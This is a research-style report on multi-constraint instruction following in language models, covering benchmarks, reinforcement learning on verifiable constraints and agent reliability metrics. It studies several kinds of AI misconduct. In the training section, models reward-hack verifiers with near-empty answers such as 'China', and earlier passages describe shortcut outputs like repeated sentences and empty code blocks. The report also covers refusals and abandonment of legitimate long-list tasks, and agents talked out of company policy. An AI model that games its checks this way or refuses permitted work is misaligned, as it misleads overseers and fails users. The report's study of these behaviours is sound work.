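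Compounding can also nearly disappear. In an earlier version of the study, Vasileva gave ten models a second task, choosing items from computer-generated scenes under up to eight constraints. On this task, φ was 0.89, close to the extreme case in which failures always coincide, because a model that misread the scene tended to fail every constraint. For models that read the scene accurately, extra constraints barely lowered the success rate.

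### A smooth decline

The fitted curve has no abrupt change, although Vasileva calls the collapse a "phase transition", a physics term for sudden changes such as water freezing. The second constraint and the seventh each remove about 31% of the remaining successes, and the largest drop in percentage points, from 69% to 47%, comes at the start. Vasileva also points out that phase transitions in mathematical constraint problems depend on how the constraints interact, whereas multiplication alone can produce this decline.

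The only apparent threshold is the number of constraints at which a model's success rate falls below half, and it depends on choosing half as the cutoff. For a target of 90%, Vasileva estimates that most models can handle only one or two constraints. The exact shape of the curve is also unsettled. In the earlier version, with 30 constraint types and 14 models, the constraint-level rate levelled off at about 16%, but with 36 types and 15 models the average no longer levelled off. It is safer to conclude that each added constraint makes results somewhat worse, and that a user who goes from five to six should not expect a sudden collapse.

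### Counting and tracking

How much a constraint's pass rate drops when a request includes other constraints depends heavily on what the constraint requires. In the table below, "alone" means the pass rate when it was the only constraint, and the last column averages over requests of every length.

| Constraint | Alone | All requests |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
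| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Make the sentences' first letters spell a word | 99% | 50% |
| Start each sentence with the last word of the one before | 86% | 30% |
| Never use the same word twice | 47% | 28% |

Each constraint added to a request lowered the pass rate for structural constraints, such as counts of words, sentences and paragraphs, by about 7.3% of its original value. For constraints on particular words and letters, the figure was 3.6%. An exact sentence count and a forbidden word look equally easy when tested alone, but they differ when combined with other constraints. A model can satisfy "include *solar*" with one word anywhere in the text. To hit a sentence count, it has to keep track until the end, while each of the other constraints affects how the sentences come out.

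Near misses support this explanation. Each checker gave a partial compliance score as well as a pass or fail, so a 48-word response to a request for 50 words scored 0.96 but still failed. For "never use the same word twice", the average partial score was 78.6%, but the pass rate was only 28.4%. Constraints with a wider gap between these two measures tended to have pass rates that fell faster as more constraints were added (the gap's correlation with the slope was −0.58). The models seem to have interpreted these constraints correctly but made errors in carrying them out.

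One request was for seven sentences whose word counts formed a palindrome. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted sentences, counted their words, and revised them when it caught mistakes. Its final counts were 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9, so two of the pairs that should have matched differed by one word. Llama 3.1 405B wrote four sentences and then repeated the first three in reverse order, which guaranteed a palindrome. The checker rightly passed this response because the specification didn't forbid repetition, though hardly anyone would want the text.

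Such shortcuts make some pass rates overstate how well the models follow instructions. When a request required a fixed number of code blocks, 82.4% of passing responses contained empty blocks.

The forbidden-letter constraint fits this explanation less well. It applies to every word, yet it kept about 95% of its original pass rate when requests had eight or more constraints. When models did break it, 71% of first violations came in the first fifth of the response. Vasileva interprets this as a conflict over vocabulary at the start, with little further loss as the text goes on. The amount of tracking a constraint requires is therefore a good but imperfect guide to whether models will break it more often as constraints are added.

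### When the constraints cannot all hold

Vasileva also wrote 444 requests that no response could satisfy, such as one that forbids the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone". No model passed any of them. A pass would have meant an error in the grading programs.

When required words conflicted with a ban on a letter, models included the words in 73% to 100% of responses, depending on the request, and obeyed the ban in at most 7%. When a request both banned digits and required numbers written as digits, models obeyed the ban 84% to 91% of the time and almost never supplied the numbers. The pattern barely changed when Vasileva placed a contradiction among two to six harmless constraints, with required words still appearing in 82% to 89% of responses.

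A user who asks for incompatible things can therefore often predict which one the model will leave out. But some of the other pairings were tested on only three requests each, and a model gets no credit in the pass rates for pointing out the contradiction.

### Hundreds of instructions

A limit of six or seven constraints looks odd beside tests in which models follow hundreds. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, introduced IFScale, which asks for a business report containing between 10 and 500 exact words. "Accountable" does not count if the list has "accountability". Twenty models wrote five reports at each length of list, and these are the shares of words that some of them included:

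| Model | 10 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| o3 (high reasoning effort) | 100% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 49.0% | 22.2% | 15.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100% | 27.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% |

Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 stayed almost perfect up to 150 words or more and then declined. GPT-4.1 declined steadily, while GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout dropped early and then levelled off. o3's results are much closer to a threshold than anything in Vasileva's average curve.

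As the lists grew, models increasingly left words out instead of using the wrong form. In lists of around 150 to 200 words, they were also more likely to miss words near the end than near the start. Putting the important rules first may help with a long list, although Vasileva found almost no effect of order with up to twelve constraints.

These are all rates for individual constraints. With 100 required words, o3's 98.2% means that its average report lacked nearly two of them. If the omissions were independent, only about 16% of its reports would be complete. The test was also lenient, since the researchers asked again after a refusal, a bare list of words or an incoherent text. Vasileva counted refusals in a response as failures.

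In May 2026, *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reported a rerun of the original test by Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems. Three of the original models scored within about 10 points of their earlier results, but newer models included all 500 words. When Arize lengthened the lists, GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at around 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000.

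The kinds of failure also changed at these lengths. Beyond 5,000 words, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used all its space on reasoning and produced little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway with a polite explanation that the request was impractical. Claude Opus 4.7 often refused outright, apparently because long lists contained combinations of words that triggered a safety filter, and Arize had to remove suspicious words and retry.

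GPT-5.5 can include about 4,950 of 5,000 required words, yet it completes fewer than half of its tasks under seven of Vasileva's constraints. These results are compatible because a report missing 50 words scores 99% on Arize's measure but zero on a task-level one. Including a word is also among the constraints for which performance fell least in Vasileva's test. Arize suggests that its result makes long instruction files practical, but acknowledges that it doesn't prove models will follow every kind of instruction in them. That caution seems right, especially for files full of counts, conditions and exceptions.

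In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) measured how often models followed every rule when asked for a short essay with 10 to 160 fairly easy rules. Five rules appeared in every request, covering the essay's length, first word, closing sentence, number of paragraphs and lack of exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 93.8% of essays with 10 rules, 75.0% with 20, 23.8% with 40 and none with 80. The best of the five models at 80 rules, Gemini 3.5 Flash, followed them all in 1.9% of essays. Presenting the rules under headings, in tables or as plain text made no consistent difference.

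Compounding explains only part of the drop. Sonnet 5's 93.8% success rate on essays with 10 rules corresponds to about 99.4% per rule, and at that rate it would have completed 77% of essays with 40 rules. It completed 23.8%, which corresponds to about 96.5% per rule. The average rule was easier in the longer lists, because the five harder ones made up a smaller share, so the lower rate per rule probably comes from the number of rules itself. A fall of three points per rule barely shows in a constraint-level score, but over 40 rules it makes the model fail most essays instead of completing most of them.

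The number of rules is thus a poor measure of what a model can handle unless the rules are alike. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, tried to create a standard unit by having GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, replace particular words in meaningless text. Every rule has the same form and exactly one right result, and none depends on another. The model could handle 37 or 38 such rules with 95% of the replacements correct, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. On IFScale, the same model included 94% of the required words when there were 10, and 65.6% when there were 50.

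## Stronger and weaker models compared

One model can be stronger than another because it has more parameters, is newer, reasons for longer before it answers, or was trained more on following instructions. Developers usually change several of these at once, so a ranking of products rarely shows which change made a model stronger.

### How COMPLEXIF builds its tasks

COMPLEXIF, the conversation test by Xu and colleagues, allows some cleaner comparisons because it covers several sizes and generations of model from the same developers. Half of the test uses format constraints that programs check. To build a task, a language model removes every output requirement from an existing request, leaving only the topic. The pipeline then draws one to three constraints from IFBench and fills in their numbers and keywords. A model playing the user plans four to ten messages that ask only for content about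 the topic, and another step adds the constraints to those messages in natural wording. Rewording could corrupt a constraint, so a program discards the task if any number or quoted phrase has changed.

GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 then plays the assistant and attempts each task. As described earlier, these attempts determine whether the task can be solved and stays in the test. This filtering left 2,243 tasks, which Xu and colleagues cut to 1,245, mainly to keep a few common constraint types from dominating. The model under test receives the whole conversation, including the earlier replies, and writes only the last response.

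The other half has 1,471 tasks modelled on AdvancedIF, with rubrics of up to 20 criteria on matters such as tone, persona and scope. The table gives the share of tasks on which each model met every constraint, with rubric scores averaged over three judges.

| Model | Format constraints | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.4% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.2% | 70.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 76.5% |
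| Qwen3.6 27B | 28.8% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.5% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.2% | 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.6% | 69.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 23.5% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 22.2% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 20.1% | 61.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 18.2% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.8% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 14.8% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 11.9% | 55.4% |
| Average | 25.1% | 64.5% |

A strong model had solved each of these tasks at least once, but the best model in the table failed more than half of the format tasks. Of the 1,168 format tasks that nearly all the models answered, 36% were solved by none of the fourteen.

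The table is somewhat unfair to the open-weight models. Xu and colleagues ran the five proprietary models (the Claudes and Geminis) with reasoning on, and every open-weight model except GPT-OSS with reasoning off. When they turned it on for Qwen3.5 27B, its score rose to 37.6%, which would have put it second. The proprietary models were also at a disadvantage, because they returned 246 of the 249 empty responses, about 4% of their output, partly because their providers' filters blocked some prompts. Neither problem puts Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead in doubt, but the reasoning setting may be the largest cause of the gap between the other proprietary models and the open-weight ones.

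### Size and newer versions

Within the Qwen3.5 family, the format score rose from 14.8% with 4 billion parameters to 15.8% with 9 billion and 22.2% with 27 billion. The largest of these models has nearly seven times as many parameters as the smallest and scored about seven points higher. Gemma 4's score rose four points between 12 and 31 billion parameters.

Newer versions sometimes scored much higher than older ones. With reasoning off, Qwen3 32B scored 11.9%, Qwen3.5 27B scored 22.2% and Qwen3.6 27B scored 28.8%, so the score more than doubled even though the newer models were slightly smaller. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 0.6 points higher than Sonnet 4.5. Versions differ in data, training methods and much else, and the scores alone can't show which changes helped Qwen.

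Xu and colleagues also found that stronger and weaker models lose about the same share of their successes as constraints accumulate. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 40.7% of tasks with one constraint and 15.3% with three, while Qwen3.5 9B went from 22.0% to 8.4%, so both kept a little over a third of their successes. Only the two Gemini models kept about half.

The filter probably makes the weaker models look more robust than they are. A three-constraint task passed only if a strong model could meet all three constraints at once, which favours easy constraints. Qwen3 32B met 16.4% of constraints that appeared alone and 26.5% of those that appeared in threes, which would be surprising if the two groups of constraints were equally hard.

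### Reasoning before answering

The largest gains in COMPLEXIF came from reasoning. Turning it on raised the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5's score from 16.0% to 28.0% and the 27-billion-parameter version's from 22.3% to 37.6%. GPT-OSS 120B scored 12.7%, 16.5% and 23.1% at its three levels of reasoning effort. The 9-billion model with reasoning beat the 27-billion model without it, but reasoning also lengthened Qwen3.5's average response from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model plan around the constraints and check a draft before answering.

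Reasoning also helped on AdvancedIF, where He and colleagues compared each model's normal setting with a minimal-reasoning one. The normal setting scored 7.5 points higher for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.6 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2.4 for GPT-5, but only 0.2 for Gemini 3 Pro.

Reasoning can slightly reduce compliance with easier constraints. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran IFEval on five Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, using the same parameters and prompts. Reasoning lowered the share of fully compliant responses for every model, by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. These net changes are small because gains and losses partly offset each other. Across the five models, between 10% and 20% of prompts changed result. For the 14-billion-parameter model, 4.8% of prompts went from fail to pass with reasoning on, and 5.4% went from pass to fail.

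Reasoning improved compliance by 5.3 points on constraints that require counting or coordination across the whole response, but lowered it by 8.5 points on constraints on exact local form, where one stray word or punctuation mark is enough to fail. Longer answers, which offer more chances for error, explain much of that loss. Among pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss was only about two points.

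Senthil Kumar sorted the constraints into these groups after seeing how Qwen3 did on them, so the Qwen3 results were bound to show a split of this kind. Four Hunyuan models, made by Tencent, provide better evidence because Senthil Kumar applied the same grouping to them unchanged. With reasoning, all four improved on the counting and coordination group, by 10.6 to 20.1 points, and got worse on the exact-form group, by 5.3 to 9.6 points. Overall, three of the four did better with reasoning and the fourth was unchanged. Reasoning seems to shift the errors towards small slips of form. Whether the total number of errors goes up or down depends on the model and the mix of constraints.

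Senthil Kumar's use of greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, may also have contributed to the harm. The same setting made Qwen3.5 9B repeat itself endlessly on most of COMPLEXIF's format tasks. The effect on the Qwen3 models can't have been that severe on IFEval, but a few runaway answers would be enough to lower a score by a point or two. For the smallest model, reasoning lengthened the typical answer by 16 words and the average one by 67, which means a few answers grew enormously.

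*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) reports that adding constraints to a problem made models worse at solving it, whatever the type of constraint. Models trained on long written chains of reasoning were generally better at solving problems, but their performance dropped more when constraints were added.

### Why different models lead on format and on meaning

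Gemini 3.1 Pro leads the format half of COMPLEXIF by 17 points over Claude Opus 4.6, which leads the rubric half by almost four points. The two halves test different skills. A format constraint may fix the exact position of a keyword or link the last word of each sentence to the next, so the model has to control individual words while still writing something sensible. Most of the rubric criteria resemble ordinary requests, such as keeping to a persona, and the hard part is noticing that a standing instruction applies to the current request. Across the fourteen models, responses met 37.5% of the format constraints and 90.6% of the rubric criteria.

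The failures described earlier fit this account. Claude Opus 4.6 broke the poem's chain by one word, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did not follow the stated limit on its knowledge.

It is less clear why these two models differ. The Claude models ran in a mode that lets the model decide how much to reason, and a request for a more elegant poem may not have triggered much checking. This is a guess, and differences in training are at least as likely an explanation. The contrast is also easy to overstate, because the fourteen models rank very similarly on the two halves (the rank correlation is 0.92). The exceptions matter mainly when choosing among the top models.

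### Uneven profiles

The unevenness is greater at the level of single constraints. Purpura and colleagues tested seven models on 4,000 business-writing prompts, each with 1 to 20 constraints from a list of 21. These are some of the results for five of the models:

| Constraint | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists using only dashes | 97% | 99% | 7% | 42% | 66% |
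| Paragraphs of 2 to 4 sentences | 87% | 88% | 87% | 64% | 82% |
| Reading-ease score of 70 to 80 | 77% | 81% | 42% | 54% | 60% |
| Avoid given keywords | 82% | 81% | 91% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Insert a placeholder for the first name | 85% | 84% | 87% | 100% | 99% |

The two Llama models have almost the same strengths and weaknesses, though one is nearly nine times the size of the other. Both do better than the two proprietary models on dash lists and reading ease, and worse on keywords and placeholders. An average over all 21 constraints would hide these differences, so someone whose work depends on one of these constraints could easily pick the wrong model.

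The DeepSeek-R1 that scored 7% is a compressed 8-billion-parameter model with the same name as a far larger one. The checker fails a response if fewer than half of its lines begin with a dash. An email with a greeting, headings, short paragraphs and a few dashed points could fail, and so would a list that uses asterisks. The model did fail to comply, but the score reflects a strong habit of formatting text differently rather than an inability to produce dashes.

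Some of the highest scores are just as doubtful. Every model scored at least 99% on avoiding contradictions and on having a clear purpose. GPT-4o mini graded both, and a response needed only 5 out of 10 to pass, a score that the grading instructions describe as neutral. A stricter judge might well have found differences between the models.

### Constraints elsewhere in a document

Compliance may fall as constraints accumulate because several compete within the same passage, or because the total number in the prompt is a burden wherever they apply. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes by giving models an outline to fill in and attaching each constraint to one section. For example, a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships must have a history section in German that uses the word "tournament" at least three times, while other sections have their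 own rules. The score is a weighted share of constraints met, with 90% of the weight on the sections and 10% on following the outline. Because this is not a task-level rate, the figures are much higher than COMPLEXIF's.

Goldstein and colleagues measured how constraints elsewhere in a document affect a section's score. They compared sections that had the same number of constraints but came from documents with few, some, many or numerous constraints overall. The table shows how the score changed with each step up that scale.

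| Model | Change per step |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | −0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | −1.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | −1.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −3.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | −4.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | −5.5% |

Over the three steps from "few" to "numerous", GPT-5 nano loses about 16% on a section whose own rules haven't changed, while Claude Opus 4.8 loses about 1%. This is one of the clearest advantages of a more capable model. Users of small models therefore have good reason to split a long specification into one request per section, but users of leading models would gain little from doing so.

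The advantage disappeared on a second kind of task, which had no outline and applied every constraint to the whole text. GPT-5 nano averaged 0.71 on these tasks, level with GPT-5.5 and above Claude Fable 5 at 0.65. The two best were open-weight models, Kimi K3 at 0.84 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 0.81. Nearly all the models still did worse on these tasks than on the first kind when Goldstein and colleagues compared only prompts with ten constraints or fewer, so the number of constraints can't explain the drop. Some prompts may contain conflicting constraints, because the pipeline doesn't check for them, but conflicts alone would not explain why Kimi K3 scored so much higher than GPT-5.5.

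Newer models often did worse too. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.80 overall, compared with 0.84 for GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.76, compared with 0.81 for Opus 4.8. The clearest case is GLM-5.3, which has the same underlying model as GLM-5.2 and differs only in later training. On the tasks without an outline, GLM-5.3 scored 0.60 and GLM-5.2 scored 0.78.

All these figures probably overstate compliance a little. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, was checked against human graders. It passed 45 of the 78 responses they had failed, but failed only 6 of the 227 they had passed.

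### Training on constraints

The later training that separates GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2 is also where developers can aim directly at compliance. The most common method is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce attempts like the high-scoring ones. Pyatkin and colleagues applied it to constraints that programs can check, as follows:

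1. Take an ordinary request and add one or more constraints, each with its verifier.
2. Have the model write 16 responses to it.
3. Run the verifiers. A response's reward is the sum of the points for the constraints it meets.
4. Compare each reward with the average of the 16, and adjust the parameters so that the words of above-average responses become more likely and those of below-average responses less likely.
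5. Repeat with new requests, typically for about 2,000 rounds.

The usual formula for the comparison in step 4 is

*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*R<sub>i</sub>* − mean of all *R*) / (standard deviation of all *R*),

where *R<sub>i</sub>* is the reward of response *i* and *A<sub>i</sub>* sets how strongly the training encourages it. Suppose the request is for a water bottle description with a word limit and two required words, worth one point each. Four responses meet both constraints, eight meet one and four meet neither. The average is 1 and the standard deviation about 0.71, so the four best responses get +1.4, the four worst get −1.4 and the rest get zero. If all 16 had failed completely, every value would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that request.

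The method therefore depends on occasional successes, and models produce many of them. *VerIF* (2025) reports that, for two models on IFEval, the chance of at least one compliant response in 64 attempts was more than 20% higher than the chance with a single attempt. Training can make some of these successes routine.

Pyatkin and colleagues trained one version of Tülu 3 8B, a small open model, on constraints alone and another with an extra reward for quality.

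| Test | Before | Constraints only | With quality reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general helpfulness) | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 | not given |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68.7 | 66.4 | not given |

None of IFBench's constraint types appeared in training, so the 19-point gain there shows that some of what the model learned carries over to new constraints. Training on up to five or six constraints per request worked better than training on fewer, even though the test prompts never have more than three.

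Rubrics extend the method to constraints that no program can check. To do this, He and colleagues first trained a model to write a rubric for any request, using thousands of rubrics by human experts as examples. A second model, trained on human verdicts, graded each response. The reward was 1 if the response met every criterion and 0 otherwise. Training this way raised Llama 4 Maverick's average AdvancedIF score by 6.7 points. The largest gain was on prompts that test a developer's standing instructions, where the score rose from 42.4% to 51.5%. On MultiChallenge, a separate test of conversations, the score rose from 37.4% to 40.3%.

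Giving partial credit for each criterion worked less well than all-or-nothing rewards, averaging 53.6% against 58.1%. A plausible reason is that a response meeting nine out of ten criteria already earns 0.9, so meeting the last one adds little reward. However, partial credit did better on conversations with instructions from earlier messages, scoring 64.4% against 56.4%.

### Satisfying the checker and ignoring the task

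Tülu 3 lost the 12 points of general helpfulness shown in the table because the verifiers never checked whether its responses did what the user asked. When Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the responses with the constraints removed from the prompts, it rated the model from before training higher. The keyword-filled answer about the flower shop was an extreme result of the same reward.

Goldstein and colleagues tracked this process in Qwen2.5-7B as it trained on the constraints that Pyatkin and colleagues had released. The median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 rounds and to 18 after 390, while the reward reached its maximum. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution in which no word appears more than four times. The model answered only "China", which received a full score because it repeats no words.

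For comparison, Goldstein and colleagues trained the same model on tasks built like those in LIFT, where most of the reward depends on whether each section covers the required content.

| Test | Before | Constraints only | Constraints and content |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

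Each kind of training improved scores most on the test that resembles it. On AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which resemble neither, the model trained on constraints alone got slightly worse and the model trained with content in the reward got slightly better, but all four changes are under two points and could easily be noise. The answers themselves are stronger evidence. After 390 rounds of training on constraints alone, 38% of answers earned at least 0.8 of the reward with fewer than 30 words, compared with none when the reward included content.

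Pyatkin and colleagues tried another remedy, the quality reward in the Tülu 3 table. A response that met its constraints gained a point if a second model rated it highly and lost half a point otherwise. This restored nearly all of the lost helpfulness but kept less than a quarter of the gain on IFBench. How to get both the helpfulness and the gain is still an open question. Until it is resolved, a jump in a model's IFBench score is weak evidence that its answers have become more useful.

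### Models released since September 2026

Few published tests of written constraints include the newest models, and on the coding tests that do, these models often now score about the same. On SvelteBench, a small test of programming tasks for the web framework Svelte, 39 models score 100%, including Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Sol but also Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Gemma 4 31B. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 98.9% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 97.8%, but these differences are too small to be meaningful.

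Models still differ on a harder test. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind another web framework, had 17 models attempt 21 coding tasks three times each. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 58 of 63 runs (92%) and Fable 5 in 57 (90%), while Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 70%. Fable 5.1, the newest of the top three, was also the fastest and least expensive of them. Its 63 runs cost $75, compared with $120 for Opus 5 and $146 for Fable 5.

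Strict output formats can still reverse a ranking of models. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tested how models handle unresolved choices in 540 tasks, and required every reply to contain only JSON, a data format that other programs can read. A Claude model gave a valid first reply in 427 tasks, and a Gemini model in 39. Under this rule, a sensible decision fails if the model adds even a line of introduction, so the Gemini result may have little to do with the quality of its decisions. The invalid replies would still fail in software that accepts only JSON.

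## Whether a model complies every time

In the Ruby on Rails test, Claude Opus 5 attempted each of 21 coding tasks three times and succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs (92%). If the five failures all fell on two tasks, it completed the other 19 (90%) every time. If they fell on five different tasks, it completed only 16 (76%) every time. A developer choosing a model for a nightly job needs to know which case applies, because a model that can do a task may still fail at it on some nights.

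### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

A model computes a score *z* for every token that could come next. The software then turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how much the draw favours the leading candidates:

P(token *i*) = e<sup>*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*</sup> / (sum of e<sup>*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*</sup> over all tokens *j*).

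Suppose the model has written "This bottle is" and, at a temperature of 1, gives "sturdy" a probability of 60% and "practically" 40%. At a temperature of 0.5, the split becomes 69% to 31%, and close to zero the model almost always writes "sturdy". The rest of the text continues from whichever word the model picked. "Practically" may well lead to "unbreakable", which would break the shop owner's fifth constraint.

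Results still vary between runs at a temperature of zero. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used that setting wherever a model allowed it, and agents still often succeeded on one run of a task and failed on another. One reason is that computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digits. In the usual number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A server's order of operations can depend on how many other requests it is handling. When two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit is enough to change which one the model picks. Users can't change the temperature of reasoning models, so they get whatever variation the provider's defaults produce.

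### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures describe repeated attempts at one task. pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* do. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> and pass^k = *p<sup>k</sup>*.

For a task with a 90% success rate, they separate quickly:

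| Attempts | At least one succeeds | All succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 81% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 66% |
| 8 | 99.999999% | 43% |

The chance that all eight runs succeed is less than half, although at least one is almost certain to succeed. The pass@k metric, which requires only one success in k attempts, suits work where a program can pick out the good attempt, such as a circuit design that a simulator can test. If every attempt reaches a customer, pass^k is more suitable because it requires all k attempts to succeed.

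Nobody knows *p* exactly, so testers run the task *n* times, count *c* successes and estimate both measures from the record. They imagine drawing *k* of the *n* runs at random. With C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, the estimates are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

The first fraction is the share of draws that contain only failures, and the second is the share with only successes. With nine successes in ten runs, there are 45 ways to choose eight runs, and nine of those ways leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 20%.

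This estimate of the chance that eight runs all succeed is right on average, although 20% seems low for a task that succeeded in nine of ten runs. If the true success rate is 90%, all ten runs succeed in 35% of such experiments, and the estimate is then 100%. Nine succeed in 39% of them, which gives an estimate of 20%, and fewer successes give estimates close to zero. These estimates average 43%, which is the true value. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power gives 43% in this experiment but averages 55% over many, which is too high. The estimate for a single task is therefore very rough, and only the average over many tasks is informative.

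### What an average over tasks hides

Consider two agents that each attempt ten tasks many times. Agent A succeeds 90% of the time on every task. Agent B always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on the tenth.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | almost 100% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1.00 |

Agent B is much easier to use, because its user can learn which task it fails and give that task to a person. Agent A's user has to check everything. Reporting only pass@8 can also make an agent look better than it is, since A scores higher than B on that measure.

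The last row of the table gives a score that Rabanser and colleagues use to distinguish the two agents. A task with an observed success rate *p* scores (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. If the agent succeeds in all five runs of a task, the task scores 1. Four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the score measures how predictable the result is, so it needs to be read alongside the success rate.

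### Customers, refunds and τ-bench

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench (tau-bench), a test in which an agent serves simulated customers under a company's written policy. The agent talks with a customer over several messages and can look up and change database records, for example to issue a refund or cancel a booking. Consistency matters here because if two customers with the same claim get different answers, at least one of them has a fair complaint, even if the agent does well on average.

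Later checks found errors in 24 of the test's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues found that success rates for all agents were higher on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set, and that the agents' confidence matched their results more closely. Run-to-run consistency did not reliably improve, probably because a wrong answer key can mark the same correct behaviour as a failure on every run, and a task that always fails counts as perfectly consistent.

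On the 26 sound tasks, a model judge also checked the full record of each conversation for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and cases where a customer talked the agent out of following the policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The newest models committed far fewer violations overall, and severe ones were rare.

### Princeton's reliability evaluation

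This work is part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project at Princeton University. Rabanser and colleagues borrowed their idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields in which an average is no defence after an accident. They divided it into four dimensions, with twelve measures in all:

| Dimension | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared the outcomes, the sequence of actions and the cost |
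| Robustness | Reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20% |
| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was, and compared the answer with the result |
| Safety | Had a model judge look for broken rules and rate the harm |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Besides τ-bench, they used GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions.

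Over those 24 months the models' success rates climbed steadily, but their overall reliability improved only a little. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. All three companies' models scored similarly, so switching supplier would not have helped much. From run to run, agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order, and their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA. Most agents coped well with broken tools. Reworded instructions caused more trouble, though how much varied considerably by model.

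The slow improvement is partly a product of how Rabanser and colleagues define reliability. They wanted measures that don't depend on ability, so their scores can hide progress. Suppose a model's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50% and then to 90% across successive versions. Its outcome consistency goes from 0.64 to 0 and back to 0.64, which looks like no progress, while its chance of five successes in a row rises from almost nothing to 3% and then to 59%. They also report a wide gap between pass@k and pass^k, which is better evidence that agents often fail at tasks they can do.

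The same caution applies to their finding that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest that a larger model varies more because it knows more ways to attempt a task. That may be true, but a small model that fails the same hard tasks on every run would also score well on consistency. Two sets of tasks, with one agent design for each, are also limited evidence for a claim about agents in general.

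### Small changes to the prompt

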